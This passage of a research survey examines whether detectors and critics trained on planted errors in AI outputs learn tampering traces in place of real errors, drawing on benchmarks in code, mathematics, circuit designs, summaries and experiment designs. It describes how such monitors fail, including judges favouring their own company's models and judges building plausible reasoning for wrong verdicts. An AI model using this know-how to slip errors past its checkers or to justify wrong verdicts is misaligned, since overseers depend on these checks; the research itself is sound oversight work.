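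| Alteration | Accuracy with autoencoder | Area under the curve with autoencoder | Accuracy without autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates from training | 93.9% | 0.984 | 68.9% |
| New templates | 83.1% | 0.975 | 54.9% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 94.6% | 0.988 | 50.9% |
| Paraphrases by Claude | 72.5% | 0.896 | 53.5% |

With the new templates, the better detector lost almost 11 points of accuracy, but its area under the curve hardly changed. The detector still ranked altered pairs above unaltered ones nearly as well, so most of the loss probably came from a cutoff that didn't suit the new data. With the new rewriter, accuracy fell by 22 points, about half of the detector's advantage over guessing, and the ranking also became clearly worse. Part of what the detector had learned was evidently specific to GPT-4o's paraphrases. All these figures come from one reward model and one dataset.

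The remaining accuracy may also come from superficial cues. The new templates share no vocabulary with the old ones, but they still end each answer with a verdict, criticism for the better answer and praise for the worse one. GPT-4o and Claude may also share habits, as the language models in Proebsting and Poliak's experiment did. Steady accuracy on a new tamperer therefore doesn't rule out a shared cue, although a fall in accuracy is good evidence of a tamperer-specific one.

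A sham edit would help here as well. GPT-4o's paraphrases reversed the reward model's preference in only 41% of the pairs it tried, and the detector learned to separate those pairs from untouched ones. The failed paraphrases could serve as sham edits, since GPT-4o wrote them for the same purpose. If the detector flagged them as often as the successful ones, it would be detecting paraphrasing rather than reversed preferences.

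### When removing the trace changes the error

All of these experiments assume that the tester can change the trace without making the error easier or harder to find. In the version of `best_window` where the spacing breaks off, restoring the spaces removes the trace but also makes the loop easier to read. If a detector loses its cue but gets better at checking the line, the two effects might cancel out, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the detector had ignored the spacing. In prose, by contrast, smoothing an awkward sentence can make a false claim harder to notice.

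Changing the tamperer has the same weakness. Claude may have chosen subtler paraphrases than GPT-4o. If so, even a detector that used no stylistic cues would have done worse on them.

Strict rules reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues measured reward models' reliance on superficial cues by changing the formatting, length or tone of the preferred answer and recording how much its score changed. They used fixed rules instead of asking a language model to rewrite the answers, and for mathematics and code they kept only versions that preserved elements such as numbers. They acknowledge that some changes may still have removed useful information or failed to remove the cue.

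In code, rerunning the tests can show that the function still fails on the same inputs, but not that the mistake is equally hard to see. To check that, a tester could point the detector to the faulty line before and after the cleanup and ask whether the line is correct. If the detector judges the line equally well both times but finds it less often on its own after the cleanup, the trace was probably guiding its search. The tester could also make the same stylistic change to code with natural errors. If detection falls just as much there, the change probably made errors harder to see in general.

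## Comparisons of planted and natural errors on the same tasks

A detector that relies on traces of tampering should find natural errors less often than planted ones, but other differences between the two sets of errors can also cause such a gap. In *Mycelium*, a survey of benchmarks for detecting false statements by language models, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only if the examples, labels and metrics, among other things, are similar enough. Two experiments reduce these differences by taking planted and natural errors from the same tasks.

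### Teaching models to notice their own mistakes

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach models to correct their own reasoning by planting errors in it. They hoped to avoid reinforcement learning, the usual method, because it takes a lot of compute. They used three small models, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles by always filling a cell with only one possible number left.

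The researchers trained the models on step-by-step solutions in a fixed format. In 80% of the solutions every step was correct, and in each of the rest the researchers planted one to four errors at random places. For example, "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252" became "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252". After each error they added the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They left the wrong step out of the loss, so the models learned to write the sentence and the correction but not the error. They also trained a control version of each model on correct solutions only.

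To make the planted errors realistic, Wu and colleagues first studied the mistakes of models trained on correct solutions. Half the errors they planted in additions were wrong carries. The other half changed one or two digits or added a random number between −100 and 100. In Sudoku, half the planted moves were invalid, for instance because they broke a rule of the puzzle, and the other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number.

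In the test, the trained model continued a solution that had been cut off right after its first error. It was counted as recognizing the error if it next wrote "Ah! I made a mistake", and as correcting it if it then wrote the right step. The natural errors came from the control models.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
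| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognition also fell steeply in the three other combinations of model and task, so Qwen2.5 on multiplication was the exception. The training raised final-answer accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by roughly 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 but not at all for Gemma 3.

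Wu and colleagues didn't count how often the models reported a mistake after a correct step, so the 100% in the table could partly reflect a tendency to report mistakes everywhere. That tendency can't explain the gap on Sudoku, because it would have led the models to report far more than 8% of the natural errors.

### The same wrong number in a different place

A detector might miss natural errors because nobody planted any like them. Wu and colleagues checked this for multiplication. They collected 100 solutions with a natural error from each control model, went back to the step just before the error, and had their program generate 10,000 planted errors there. For Qwen2.5, the program reproduced the natural error exactly, digit for digit, in 95.3% of cases. For Gemma 3 the figure was 99.0%, and for Llama 3.2 it was 96.0%. The models had seen about 100,000 planted errors in training, so missing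 types of error can't easily account for their failure on multiplication. (There was no such check for Sudoku, where missing types remain a possible explanation.)

The coverage figures rest on a lenient test, because an error counts as covered if it turns up at least once in 10,000 attempts. When the program alters a multiplication step, it produces any particular answer that is off by up to 100 at least about once in 4,000 attempts. Such an answer would count as covered more than 90% of the time, even though the program rarely plants it. By a stricter measure, the program would plant exactly the same error more than 15% of the time for 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, but for only 30% of Gemma 3's. Qwen2.5 also had a much smaller drop in recognition, so how often each error appears in training may matter. But this compares just two models, and Qwen2.5 is a specialized mathematics model whose control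 version solved 92% of the multiplication problems.

A break in style can't explain the result either, since every step has the same format. The remaining explanation is how well the number fits its context. The program plants errors at random places, including steps that are easy for the model. The model would almost certainly have written the right number at those steps, so a wrong one is very unexpected. A model can do well in training by reporting a mistake whenever it would have been unlikely to write the last step itself.

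This rule fails on natural errors. The control models always chose their most likely continuation, even when it was wrong. The trained model would probably have assigned these wrong steps a high probability too, because it started from the same base model and learned from mostly the same kind of data. The same wrong number can therefore stand out in one solution but not in another.

It is unclear whether this is a tampering artifact. The rule resembles a shortcut, since an unlikely step isn't necessarily wrong, but actually checking the work would produce a similar gap. A model that redoes the addition will catch a planted error if it can add correctly. When the error is natural, the model will often make the same mistake, arrive at the same wrong number and miss the error.

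Qwen2.5's corrections on multiplication suggest that it doesn't detect errors only by redoing the calculation. It corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, although it detected 78% of the natural ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it wrote the same wrong step again. A model that flags a step as wrong and then repeats it can't have been comparing the step with a better answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn separate mechanisms for computing a step and for checking it, without learning to use the check to change the computation, but they leave the actual mechanism open.

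A sham edit could help to show whether a model is detecting errors or traces of tampering. In Sudoku, several cells can often be filled next, so a tester could insert a correct move that the model was unlikely to choose. If the model then reported a mistake, it would be reacting to how unexpected the move was. A tester could also give one model another model's natural errors, though the first model might not have made those errors itself.

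### Errors that the model already believes

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides evidence that models have particular trouble correcting their own errors. Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering, and placed the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, models were 64.5% less likely to correct the statement when it was in their own answer, so a typical model that corrects 60 errors in users' messages would correct about 21 of the same errors in its own answers. This effect can't explain the gap that Wu and colleagues found, because both kinds of error in their test appeared in the model's own working.

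When Tsui presented models with their own natural errors as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. These were errors that the model had made and not corrected, so they will include many that it doesn't know enough to catch. Planted errors aren't selected in this way, so they can be easier for the model to catch even if they contain no trace of tampering. Tsui points out that the cause of the remaining failures is ambiguous, since a model may lack the knowledge or just fail to use it.

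Planted errors can also clash with the text that follows. A model that makes a natural error usually goes on to use the wrong result, whereas a tamperer may change only one number. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether this affects models that judge mathematical reasoning. They edited 720 correct solutions with fixed rules. When they changed only the final answer, the two larger of their three judges rejected far more solutions. When they also replaced the number throughout the reasoning, so that the reasoning supported the wrong answer, those judges accepted the wrong answer more often.

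But a clash with the surrounding steps doesn't always help judges catch an error. Changing one number in the middle of the working had no measurable effect, although the steps around it no longer supported it. The three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of these solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. These judges had no training on planted errors. A detector with such training might learn to look for clashes in the middle too, and would then be badly prepared for natural errors that the later steps repeat.

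### Hardware designs with two bugs each

In the second experiment, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 general-purpose language models, none trained on the planted errors, to review code that describes digital circuits. Each model saw a specification and one module, and had to judge without running the code whether the module was correct.

Mahmud had a natural bug and a planted bug for each of 42 designs. The natural bug came from a code-writing model that had tried to implement the specification and failed. The planted bug came from a program that made one small change to a correct module, such as replacing an operator or reversing a comparison. A simulator had to confirm that each faulty module failed its tests and that the correct one passed.

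Together, the 12 reviewers made 504 judgments of each kind of bug. They missed 28 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 planted ones (1.8%). Ten of the 12 missed more natural bugs than planted ones, one missed equally many, and one missed one planted bug and no natural ones. They wrongly rejected the correct modules at almost the same rate in both conditions (22% and 21%), as expected, since the correct modules were the same.

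The difference is statistically significant when the 504 judgments are pooled, but they are not independent. All 12 reviewers judged the same 42 natural bugs, so a few unusually hard ones could account for many of the misses. One weak reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, made 9 of the 28 misses on natural bugs and 4 of the 9 on planted ones. Without it, the totals are 19 and 5 out of 462, so the gap doesn't depend on that reviewer.

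The reviewers received no examples of planted bugs, so they can't have learned a shortcut from this dataset. The gap shows that these planted bugs were easier to detect. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. Familiarity may also help, because most of the correct modules come from a public benchmark that may be in the reviewers' training data. A reviewer that has memorized the original could detect the changed symbol.

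How easy a planted bug is to catch depends on the type of change. Reviewers missed the 50 planted bugs in the full set 10 times in 600 judgments. Six of those misses were on bugs that swap the two outcomes of a conditional expression, a type reviewers missed 5% of the time, nearly as often as natural bugs. They never missed a swapped logical operator in 132 judgments. Planting only swapped outcomes might have produced almost no gap between planted and natural bugs, while planting only swapped logical operators would have produced a larger gap than the full set did.

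### Natural bugs that weren't bugs

Mahmud began with 120 pairs of correct and faulty modules, most of the faulty ones natural. Six of the supposedly faulty modules turned out to do the same thing as the correct ones, and had failed their tests only because of how the simulator works. Three contained an explicit delay that made the simulated output arrive late, and three differed only in how the simulation started.

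These six pairs accounted for 59 of the reviewers' 118 apparent misses. For one pair, all 12 reviewers had rightly called the module correct. Three of the six came from one specially trained code-writing model that had contributed ten supposed bugs. Most reviewers had seemed to miss 30 to 50% of them, which looked like a blind spot. After Mahmud removed the three false bugs, nine of the 12 reviewers missed none of the remaining seven.

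Mahmud had taken the natural bugs from a collection in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026). Zhu and Ranawat had run into a similar problem when they tested whether giving a model the specification helped it repair code. For one group of results, the apparent effect was positive under one verification method and negative under the other, the two methods being simulation and formal verification. Almost all of the difference came from how they treated resets and the first clock cycle.

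Such mistakes in the answer key make detectors look worse on natural errors than they are. The comparison on 42 designs excludes the six false bugs, but a tester who hadn't looked for them could easily have concluded from the resulting misses that detectors depend on traces of planting.

### Whether the reviewers had found the bug

A reviewer can also catch bugs by rejecting almost everything. On the 114 pairs that remained after the audit, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct modules. Mahmud therefore checked the explanations for all 1,309 correct verdicts of "buggy". These verdicts covered 114 faulty modules, 97 with natural bugs and 17 with bugs that engineers had planted by hand.

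Two language models from different companies judged whether each explanation identified the real defect, claimed one that didn't exist or was too vague to tell. They saw the specification, both modules and the simulator's report, but not the reviewer's name. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation that the judges had labeled false.

The judges found that 94.3% of the explanations identified the real defect. They labeled 50 explanations false, and the human check confirmed 48 of those. The best reviewer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a correct explanation for all 113 bugs it flagged. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged one module whose reset worked the wrong way, but their explanations cited legal syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset.

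The judges agreed on 93% of the explanations, though each was up to 9 points more generous to reviewers from its own company. The audit makes it unlikely that the strong reviewers caught these bugs by rejecting everything. It didn't cover the bugs the program planted, so it can't show whether the reviewers explained natural bugs worse than planted ones.

### Word swaps in summaries

Detectors of factual errors in summaries showed a much larger gap several years earlier. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained detectors to compare a summary with the news article it came from. A program created false summaries by swapping names, numbers and pronouns in correct ones, adding negations or inserting noise. Goyal and Durrett tested three detector designs on new planted errors and on errors that summarization models had made. The articles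 came from two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Guessing would score 50%.

| Errors in the test | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the program | 95–96% | 94–96% |
| Made by summarization models | 72–77% | 51–54% |

On XSum, the detectors were almost useless for natural errors despite their excellent scores on planted ones. Goyal and Durrett attribute this to the types of error. XSum's summaries are very short and loosely worded, and 60% of the errors a strong summarization model made there introduced information that wasn't in the article. Most errors on CNN/Daily Mail came from condensing or merging sentences, which often garbled who did what. The program's swaps imitated these mistakes almost only by changing pronouns.

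They also tried a less artificial way of planting errors. They asked a paraphrasing model for several versions of a correct summary and used its tenth choice, which was more likely to contain a mistake than its first. Detectors trained on these errors scored over 90% on new errors of the same kind, but they did no better than the other detectors on CNN/Daily Mail's natural errors and scored only 52 to 54% on XSum's.

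Training on natural errors worked better on XSum. The best detector trained on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the errors reached 78.7%. On CNN/Daily Mail, however, the best score for such detectors was only 55.9%, compared with 76.7% for a detector trained on word swaps. The drop from 78.7% to 55.9% involved only natural errors, so a change of dataset alone can lower scores by more than 20 points.

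The word swaps may also have left traces. One of the paper's examples says that Apple faces accusations over "her" new iPhone, and another contains the phrase "has has". A detector could flag both without using the article. Goyal and Durrett show that the types of error differ, but not how much of the gap comes from those differences and how much from such traces. Testing a version of the detector given only the summaries would have provided some indication.

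### When a gap is evidence of an artifact

Some gaps come from how testers choose the clean examples. In the bug-detection study by He and colleagues, replacing planted bugs with natural ones lowered precision by 7%, far less than it lowered recall. They then added a large amount of correct code to imitate real projects, and precision fell to 3%. This second fall would happen to almost any detector. Correct functions outnumber buggy ones by roughly 2,000 to 1 in practice, according to an estimate they cite. If a detector catches 40% of bugs and flags 10% of correct functions, 80% of its alarms are right on a test with equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, but only about 0.2% are right at 2,000 to 1. Both kinds of error should therefore appear among the same clean examples, in the same proportion.

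Finding no gap is also weaker evidence than it seems. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector of false claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, trained only on claims planted by a language model. Among 1,161 real reviews, it found all 20 of the false claims that people had identified. This is encouraging, particularly because its performance on planted claims hardly changed when other models planted them. But with only 20 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 83%. The detector also had a false alarm rate of 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms if that rate is per review.

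Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Speech*, found a detector that did well on natural errors but still relied on a trace of planted ones. They trained detectors on genuine news articles and on false versions written by language models, so machine-written style always went with falsehood. On real misinformation in Russian and Kazakh, the detectors scored between 0.82 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers rewrote true articles without changing any facts, the share that one detector flagged rose from 35.2% to 100%. Another detector flagged 58.6% of the rewritten articles, so dependence on style varied between models. The scores on real misinformation may also partly reflect style, because the true items were articles from news outlets and the false ones were claims and stories that a fact-checking organization had collected.

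Before linking a gap between detection rates for planted and natural errors to artifacts, a tester needs to know how large the gap is without training on planted errors. Suppose that an untrained detector catches 60% of planted errors and 50% of natural ones, and that training raises these figures to 90% and 55%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 35. The original 10 points reflect a difference in difficulty, like the gap in Mahmud's experiment, and the other 25 appeared during training. This comparison requires an untrained detector that can already do the task. The control models of Wu and colleagues couldn't be used because they had never learned to announce mistakes, so they would have failed on both kinds of error however easy the errors were.

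A gap that grows with training can still arise because the detector was trained on the wrong types of error, or because the planted errors are easier to learn. The tester can make these explanations less likely by comparing errors of the same type and checking that the detector finds both sets equally often before training. The source of the natural errors also matters for a critic, because a critic built from the model that made them may share the misunderstanding behind them. McAleese and colleagues' comparison of CriticGPT with a similarly trained ChatGPT on natural bugs controlled for some differences in training, but not for the type of bug.

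Even when planted and natural errors are well matched, a gap between the trained detector's success rates on them doesn't show that the trace is the cause. To establish the cause, the tester needs the two-by-two design. The trace accounts for the gap if removing it from the planted errors lowers the detector's success rate to its rate on natural errors of the same type and difficulty.

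## Checking whether the detector gives the right reason

A detector that flags `best_window` because the function's spacing changes hasn't identified the error. If a tester asks it for a reason, it is likely to name a line that is fine or give an answer too vague to check. The tester can compare the reason with the tamperer's description of the error.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, tested a version of this idea on SNLI's sentence pairs, for which they had collected written explanations of the labels. They trained one small network to predict the label from the hypothesis alone and another to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone. On 100 test items, the first network got 66 labels right, but the second network's explanations earned only 6.83 points out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete ones. Explanations are harder to get right than labels, but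 a comparable network that read both sentences wrote correct ones about half the time. The networks could use the crowd workers' habits to infer the label much more often than the reason for it.

These networks weren't given the premise, so they lacked much of the information needed for an explanation. A critic reads the whole answer and doesn't have this limitation.

### Wrong reasons without a trace

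Detectors also give wrong reasons for errors that nobody planted, which have no traces of tampering. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check its own answers to difficult science questions and competition mathematics problems. Only about a quarter of its rejections came with a correct explanation of the error.

A detector can give the wrong reason because it rejects too much. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) replaced one step in each of 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems with a rewrite that didn't follow from the step before. Three language models acting as judges reported an error in 88 to 94% of the altered solutions, but named the exact step in only 56 to 68%. They also reported an error in 40 to 55% of the unaltered solutions, so many of the wrong locations were probably false alarms. The weaker reviewers in Mahmud's audit of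 circuit designs also rejected most designs and sometimes cited defects that didn't exist.

A detector may also correctly reject an answer without locating the error. Recchia and colleagues scored models separately on their verdicts and on the errors they identified. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at identifying the first error. Every flawed solution in that dataset leads to a wrong answer, so a model that can answer the question itself can reject the solution without finding the faulty step.

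A wrong reason is only weak evidence that the detector relied on a trace of the planting. The evidence would be stronger if the detector gave wrong reasons more often for planted errors than for natural errors of the same type and difficulty.

### Choosing between two experiment designs

Ebadian and colleagues checked models' reasons on a much larger scale. *Tampered ML* contains 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. In each pair, one design comes from a published machine-learning paper and the other is a copy with a planted flaw. The median edit affects only about 20 words.

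Ebadian and colleagues used a language model to screen each pair for cues that would give the tampered design away. They allowed one attempt to repair a pair that failed before discarding it. The model screened one pair at a time, so it couldn't detect a pattern that appears only across many pairs. To make the benchmark harder, the researchers removed pairs that a group of models solved too easily. This would also have removed many pairs with a cue that an untrained model could use.

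The models had to choose the sounder design. They judged each pair twice, once with the original first and once with it second, and got credit only if they were right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 did about as well, although it declined to judge 7.8% of the pairs and the researchers used Opus 5's answers for those. An older model, Opus 4.6, was right 66% of the time when each judgment was counted separately, but scored 43% when both had to be right. Since roughly one pair in seven may lack a clear flaw, even a perfect judge would probably score below 100%.

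### Right in one order only

A model that tends to pick whichever design comes first will sometimes be right by luck. To find out how often this happened, Ebadian and colleagues collected 8,781 cases from 19 models in which a model chose correctly with the designs in one order and wrongly with the order reversed. They then had Opus 4.7 compare the reasoning behind each correct choice with the description of the planted flaw.

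| What the reasoning identified | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The altered element, how it was altered and why that is a flaw | 7,507 | 85.5% |
| The altered element, but not the planted flaw | 1,266 | 14.4% |
| No flaw in the tampered design | 8 | 0.1% |

The share in the top row ranged from 73.5% to 92.6% across the audited models, which didn't include Opus 5 or Fable 5. Two models from other companies rechecked 80 of the cases in that row. One agreed with 79 of them and the other with 73, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of auditor.

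The two designs differ by only about 20 words, so almost any reason for choosing between them will concern the altered element. This makes the 0.1% weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. The 85.5% is better evidence, because the model also had to explain why the change was a flaw.

However, in each of these cases the same model chose the flawed design when it saw the pair in the other order. One model called it a "red flag" that the tampered design left certain failures out of a win rate, but praised the same decision when the designs were swapped. A correct explanation in one order therefore doesn't show that the model based its verdict on that explanation.

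The audit also provides little evidence about tampering artifacts, because it left out cases where the model was right in both orders. A model that relied on a cue marking the tampered design would tend to be right both times, since the cue is present in either order. Someone looking for artifacts would need to audit those cases too, preferably using a model trained on similar pairs.

### Flaws that looked like strengths

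When Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong choices, they repeatedly found that models preferred the tampered design because it seemed more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to standard practice. This is the opposite of the usual worry that planting an error makes an output look suspicious. In one case, a model noticed that the captions in the tampered design leaked some information to the method being tested, but chose that design anyway because the leak was "explicitly disclosed" and the other design left the procedure unspecified.

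Ebadian and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurred, but the way they built the pairs may have contributed to the preference for specific designs. When a paper doesn't state a detail, their procedure records it as unspecified, so a tamperer who fills it in with a bad choice makes the design both flawed and more specific.

Training on the labels could reverse this preference. Suppose the tampered design is the more specific one in 60% of pairs. A model that chooses the more specific design would be right 40% of the time, so training would teach it to choose the vaguer one and be right 60% of the time. On real proposals, that model would penalize researchers for describing their methods carefully. A low score from untrained models therefore doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts, because the models may be using a predictive cue in the wrong direction.

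The researchers themselves warn of such surface cues. They ask people not to train on the benchmark, and the released files contain a marker that helps detect whether a model was trained on them.

### One design at a time

Showing both designs together also reveals where the edit is. A model can narrow its search to about 20 words just by comparing the texts, and an edit trace gives a critic the same help. A reviewer of a real proposal has no clean copy to compare it with.

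In another experiment, Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design separately three times, from 0 to 100. A model was right about a pair if it gave the original the higher average score, and ties counted as half. Guessing would again be right half the time. On 1,000 pairs, every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it compared the two designs directly. Opus 5 was still the best, but it was right about only 68.8% of pairs. Whether a model got a pair right by scoring was only weakly correlated with whether it got that pair right by direct comparison, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.26.

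Having to search for the flaw probably explains part of this drop, but a model can also find the flaw and still not score the original higher. For example, it may give both designs the same low score because of a more serious objection that applies to both. The prompt also asked for the main concern in a short phrase. Comparing those phrases with the planted flaws would show more directly how often the models found the flaw without a second design for comparison.

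### A visible seam in a mathematical solution

Taşaltı and colleagues planted several kinds of error in the same 720 mathematical solutions, so readers can compare a conspicuous trace with less conspicuous edits. In one version, they deleted the last quarter of the working and put the original answer back on a new line, which left a visible break in the reasoning. Three judges assessed every version three times, and the majority verdict counted.

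| Version of the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter deleted, correct answer kept | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The seam and the missing reasoning together lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points, although the instructions listed missing steps as a type of error. The missing reasoning may not always have mattered, because reasoning models often reach an answer early and use the rest of the solution to check it. Still, these judges evidently didn't treat a visible seam as a strong sign of an error.

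A detector trained on such solutions would probably learn very quickly to notice the break. Checking its reasons wouldn't reveal this, because "The solution stops before it derives the answer" is both a correct criticism of the truncated version and a description of the trace.

The versions with a wrong answer raise a similar problem. When only the last number is wrong, a judge can correctly object that the working leads to a different number. But by Eisenstein's criterion this mismatch is an artifact, because using the wrong number throughout removes it without making the answer right. A judge that relies only on the mismatch to detect these errors would pass an audit of its reasons and still miss a natural error when the working leads to the same wrong answer.

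When the wrong number appeared throughout the solution, Qwen3.6 was more likely to accept it if it was plausible. It accepted 71% of these solutions when the wrong answer was within 1% of the right one, but only 26% when it was more than twice as large. The size of the change made no such difference for numbers altered in the middle of the working.

### What a correct explanation proves

A detector that can explain an error might not have found it unaided. Mittal and Arike give some idea of how far apart these abilities can be. In a separate test, they gave the judges the steps up to a chosen point and asked only whether the last of them followed from the others. Their detection and false alarm rates give these balanced accuracies:

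| Judge | Pointed to the step | Given the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83% | 70% |

The whole solutions had a median of 13 steps, so a judge had more places to raise a false alarm, but anyone searching for an error has the same difficulty. A trace that points to the right step could give a judge much of the advantage shown in the middle column.

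An earlier experiment also found a difference between finding mistakes and correcting them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested whether Google's PaLM 2 could find the first mistake in its own solutions to five kinds of reasoning task. With the best of three prompting methods, it correctly located the mistake, or recognised that there was none, in only 25% of solutions. When the researchers gave it the location and had it redo that step, it corrected 18 to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Knowing the location helped, since redoing a randomly chosen step corrected 5 to 22%.

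Even a trace that doesn't point to the error can help a detector explain it. Ebadian and colleagues tested two models on 896 of the harder pairs in *Tampered ML*. Both models did better when told that one design in each pair contained a planted flaw than when simply asked which design was sounder, and better still when also told the type of flaw. A break in style could alert a critic that there is a planted flaw, and a familiar habit of the tamperer could indicate its type. The critic would then look harder, or look for the right kind of flaw, and might give a good explanation.

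A critic may also reach its verdict first and explain it afterward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes judges that construct a plausible derivation to support a wrong decision. A critic that reached the right decision by noticing a trace could presumably do the same, perhaps more easily, since a tampered answer contains a real error for it to find.

A detector can also give the right reason after checking very little. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu and colleagues note that existing tests usually make a scientific claim false by changing its most conspicuous part, such as a number or the direction of a trend. A model that checks only that part can still reject the claim for the right reason. For their main experiment, the researchers therefore wrote false claims in which the conspicuous part was true and the error lay elsewhere, often in how several facts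 fitted together. All eight commercial models they tested caught fewer of these. On claims about charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of the usual false claims but only 60.6% of the new ones.

Asking for reasons still exposes detectors that notice only the trace or reject nearly everything. To measure how well a critic searches, a tester can compare how often it explains the error on its own with how often it does so when the tester points to the line. For the invented critic that uses a trace to choose which lines to examine, these rates are 40% and 50%. Dividing the first by the second shows that it found the right line 80% of the time. Without the trace, the same calculation gives 10%. The tester should also point to some correct lines, because otherwise the pointing reveals that there is an error.

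## Ways of removing the traces, and what they cost

A builder who finds an unused variable in every tampered function can delete those variables. Removing traces that nobody has identified requires broader changes, which can make labels wrong or leave new traces.

### Rewriting the whole output

In a full rewrite, a language model rewrites the entire output after the tamperer has planted the error, with instructions to keep the content the same. In the version of `best_window` with inconsistent spacing, the rewriter would space every line alike, give both counters the same name, and probably tidy up a leftover `n`. A full rewrite works best against edit traces and breaks in style. It does little about the tamperer's habits, because a faithful rewrite preserves the error itself, such as a last loop that stops one step early.

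The clean outputs have to go through the same rewriter. Otherwise the detector can learn the rewriter's style as a sign of error. Because that style runs through the whole output, it may be easier to pick up than the original trace. One of the false-news detectors that Aristombayeva and colleagues trained had this fault and flagged every true article that the researchers had rewritten. Ideally, the rewriter is the model whose outputs the detector will check, so that the detector trains on the style it will be used on.

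Rewriting can also change whether an output is correct. Suppose a builder rewrites 1,000 tampered outputs and 1,000 clean ones, and the rewriter repairs 15% of the planted errors and breaks 3% of the clean outputs without the builder noticing. Then 150 outputs labelled wrong are right and 30 labelled right are wrong, so 180 of the 2,000 labels are false. A perfect error detector would flag only 85% of the outputs labelled wrong and pass 97% of those labelled right, for a balanced accuracy of 91%. A detector could score higher by recognising the repaired outputs as tampered, which the rewrite was supposed to prevent.

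Nobody knows in advance which 180 labels are false, so someone has to recheck all 2,000 outputs. This takes little effort for code with good tests. For medical answers, the clinicians working for Recchia and colleagues reported a median of 29 minutes per question. At that rate, rechecking all 2,000 would take about 970 hours.

The recheck identifies 150 repaired outputs, which make good clean examples because they went through the whole tampering procedure and came out correct. It also finds 30 broken outputs, which are useful because they contain natural errors that the rewriter made when it was supposed to preserve the content. The 850 planted errors that survived are probably harder to detect than the original 1,000, since the rewriter is more likely to have repaired the conspicuous ones.

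A researcher could test whether a rewrite improves a detector by training two detectors on the same planted errors, one with the rewrite and one without, and testing both on natural errors. Image researchers have made a similar comparison.

### Blending the edges of a pasted patch

Factories and hospitals want software that can spot types of defects or diseases that nobody has listed beforehand. One way to train it is to paste patches from elsewhere into normal images and have a network learn to mark them. A pasted patch usually has a visible edge. *Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation* (2021) warns that a network may overfit to such obvious differences and then generalise poorly to subtler anomalies. Many medical anomalies have no sharp edges.

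Poisson blending hides the edge. It keeps the detail inside the patch but shifts the pixel values so that they match the surroundings at the border. Let Ω be the region under the patch, v the patch's gradient (how its brightness changes from one pixel to the next) and f* the original image. The method chooses the new pixel values f that minimise

∬_Ω |∇f − v|², with f = f* on the border of Ω.

In *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*, Schlüter, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of pasting and tested the resulting networks on real manufacturing defects in ten kinds of object and five kinds of texture. Two of the methods differ essentially only in the blending. Both paste a patch from another image into the same position, but one averages the pixel values of the two images, which can leave an edge, and the other uses Poisson blending.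 With Poisson blending, the average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.819 to 0.889. It rose for 13 of the 15 categories and fell for capsules and hazelnuts.

Hiding the edge created a problem similar to that of a full rewrite. Schlüter and colleagues note that some blended patches are so subtle that they may just be normal variation, in which case the label is wrong. Their method moves and resizes each patch before blending it, then bases the label on how much each pixel changed. This rechecks the label with little extra work. The method scored 0.972, compared with 0.959 when the labels recorded only whether a pixel had changed.

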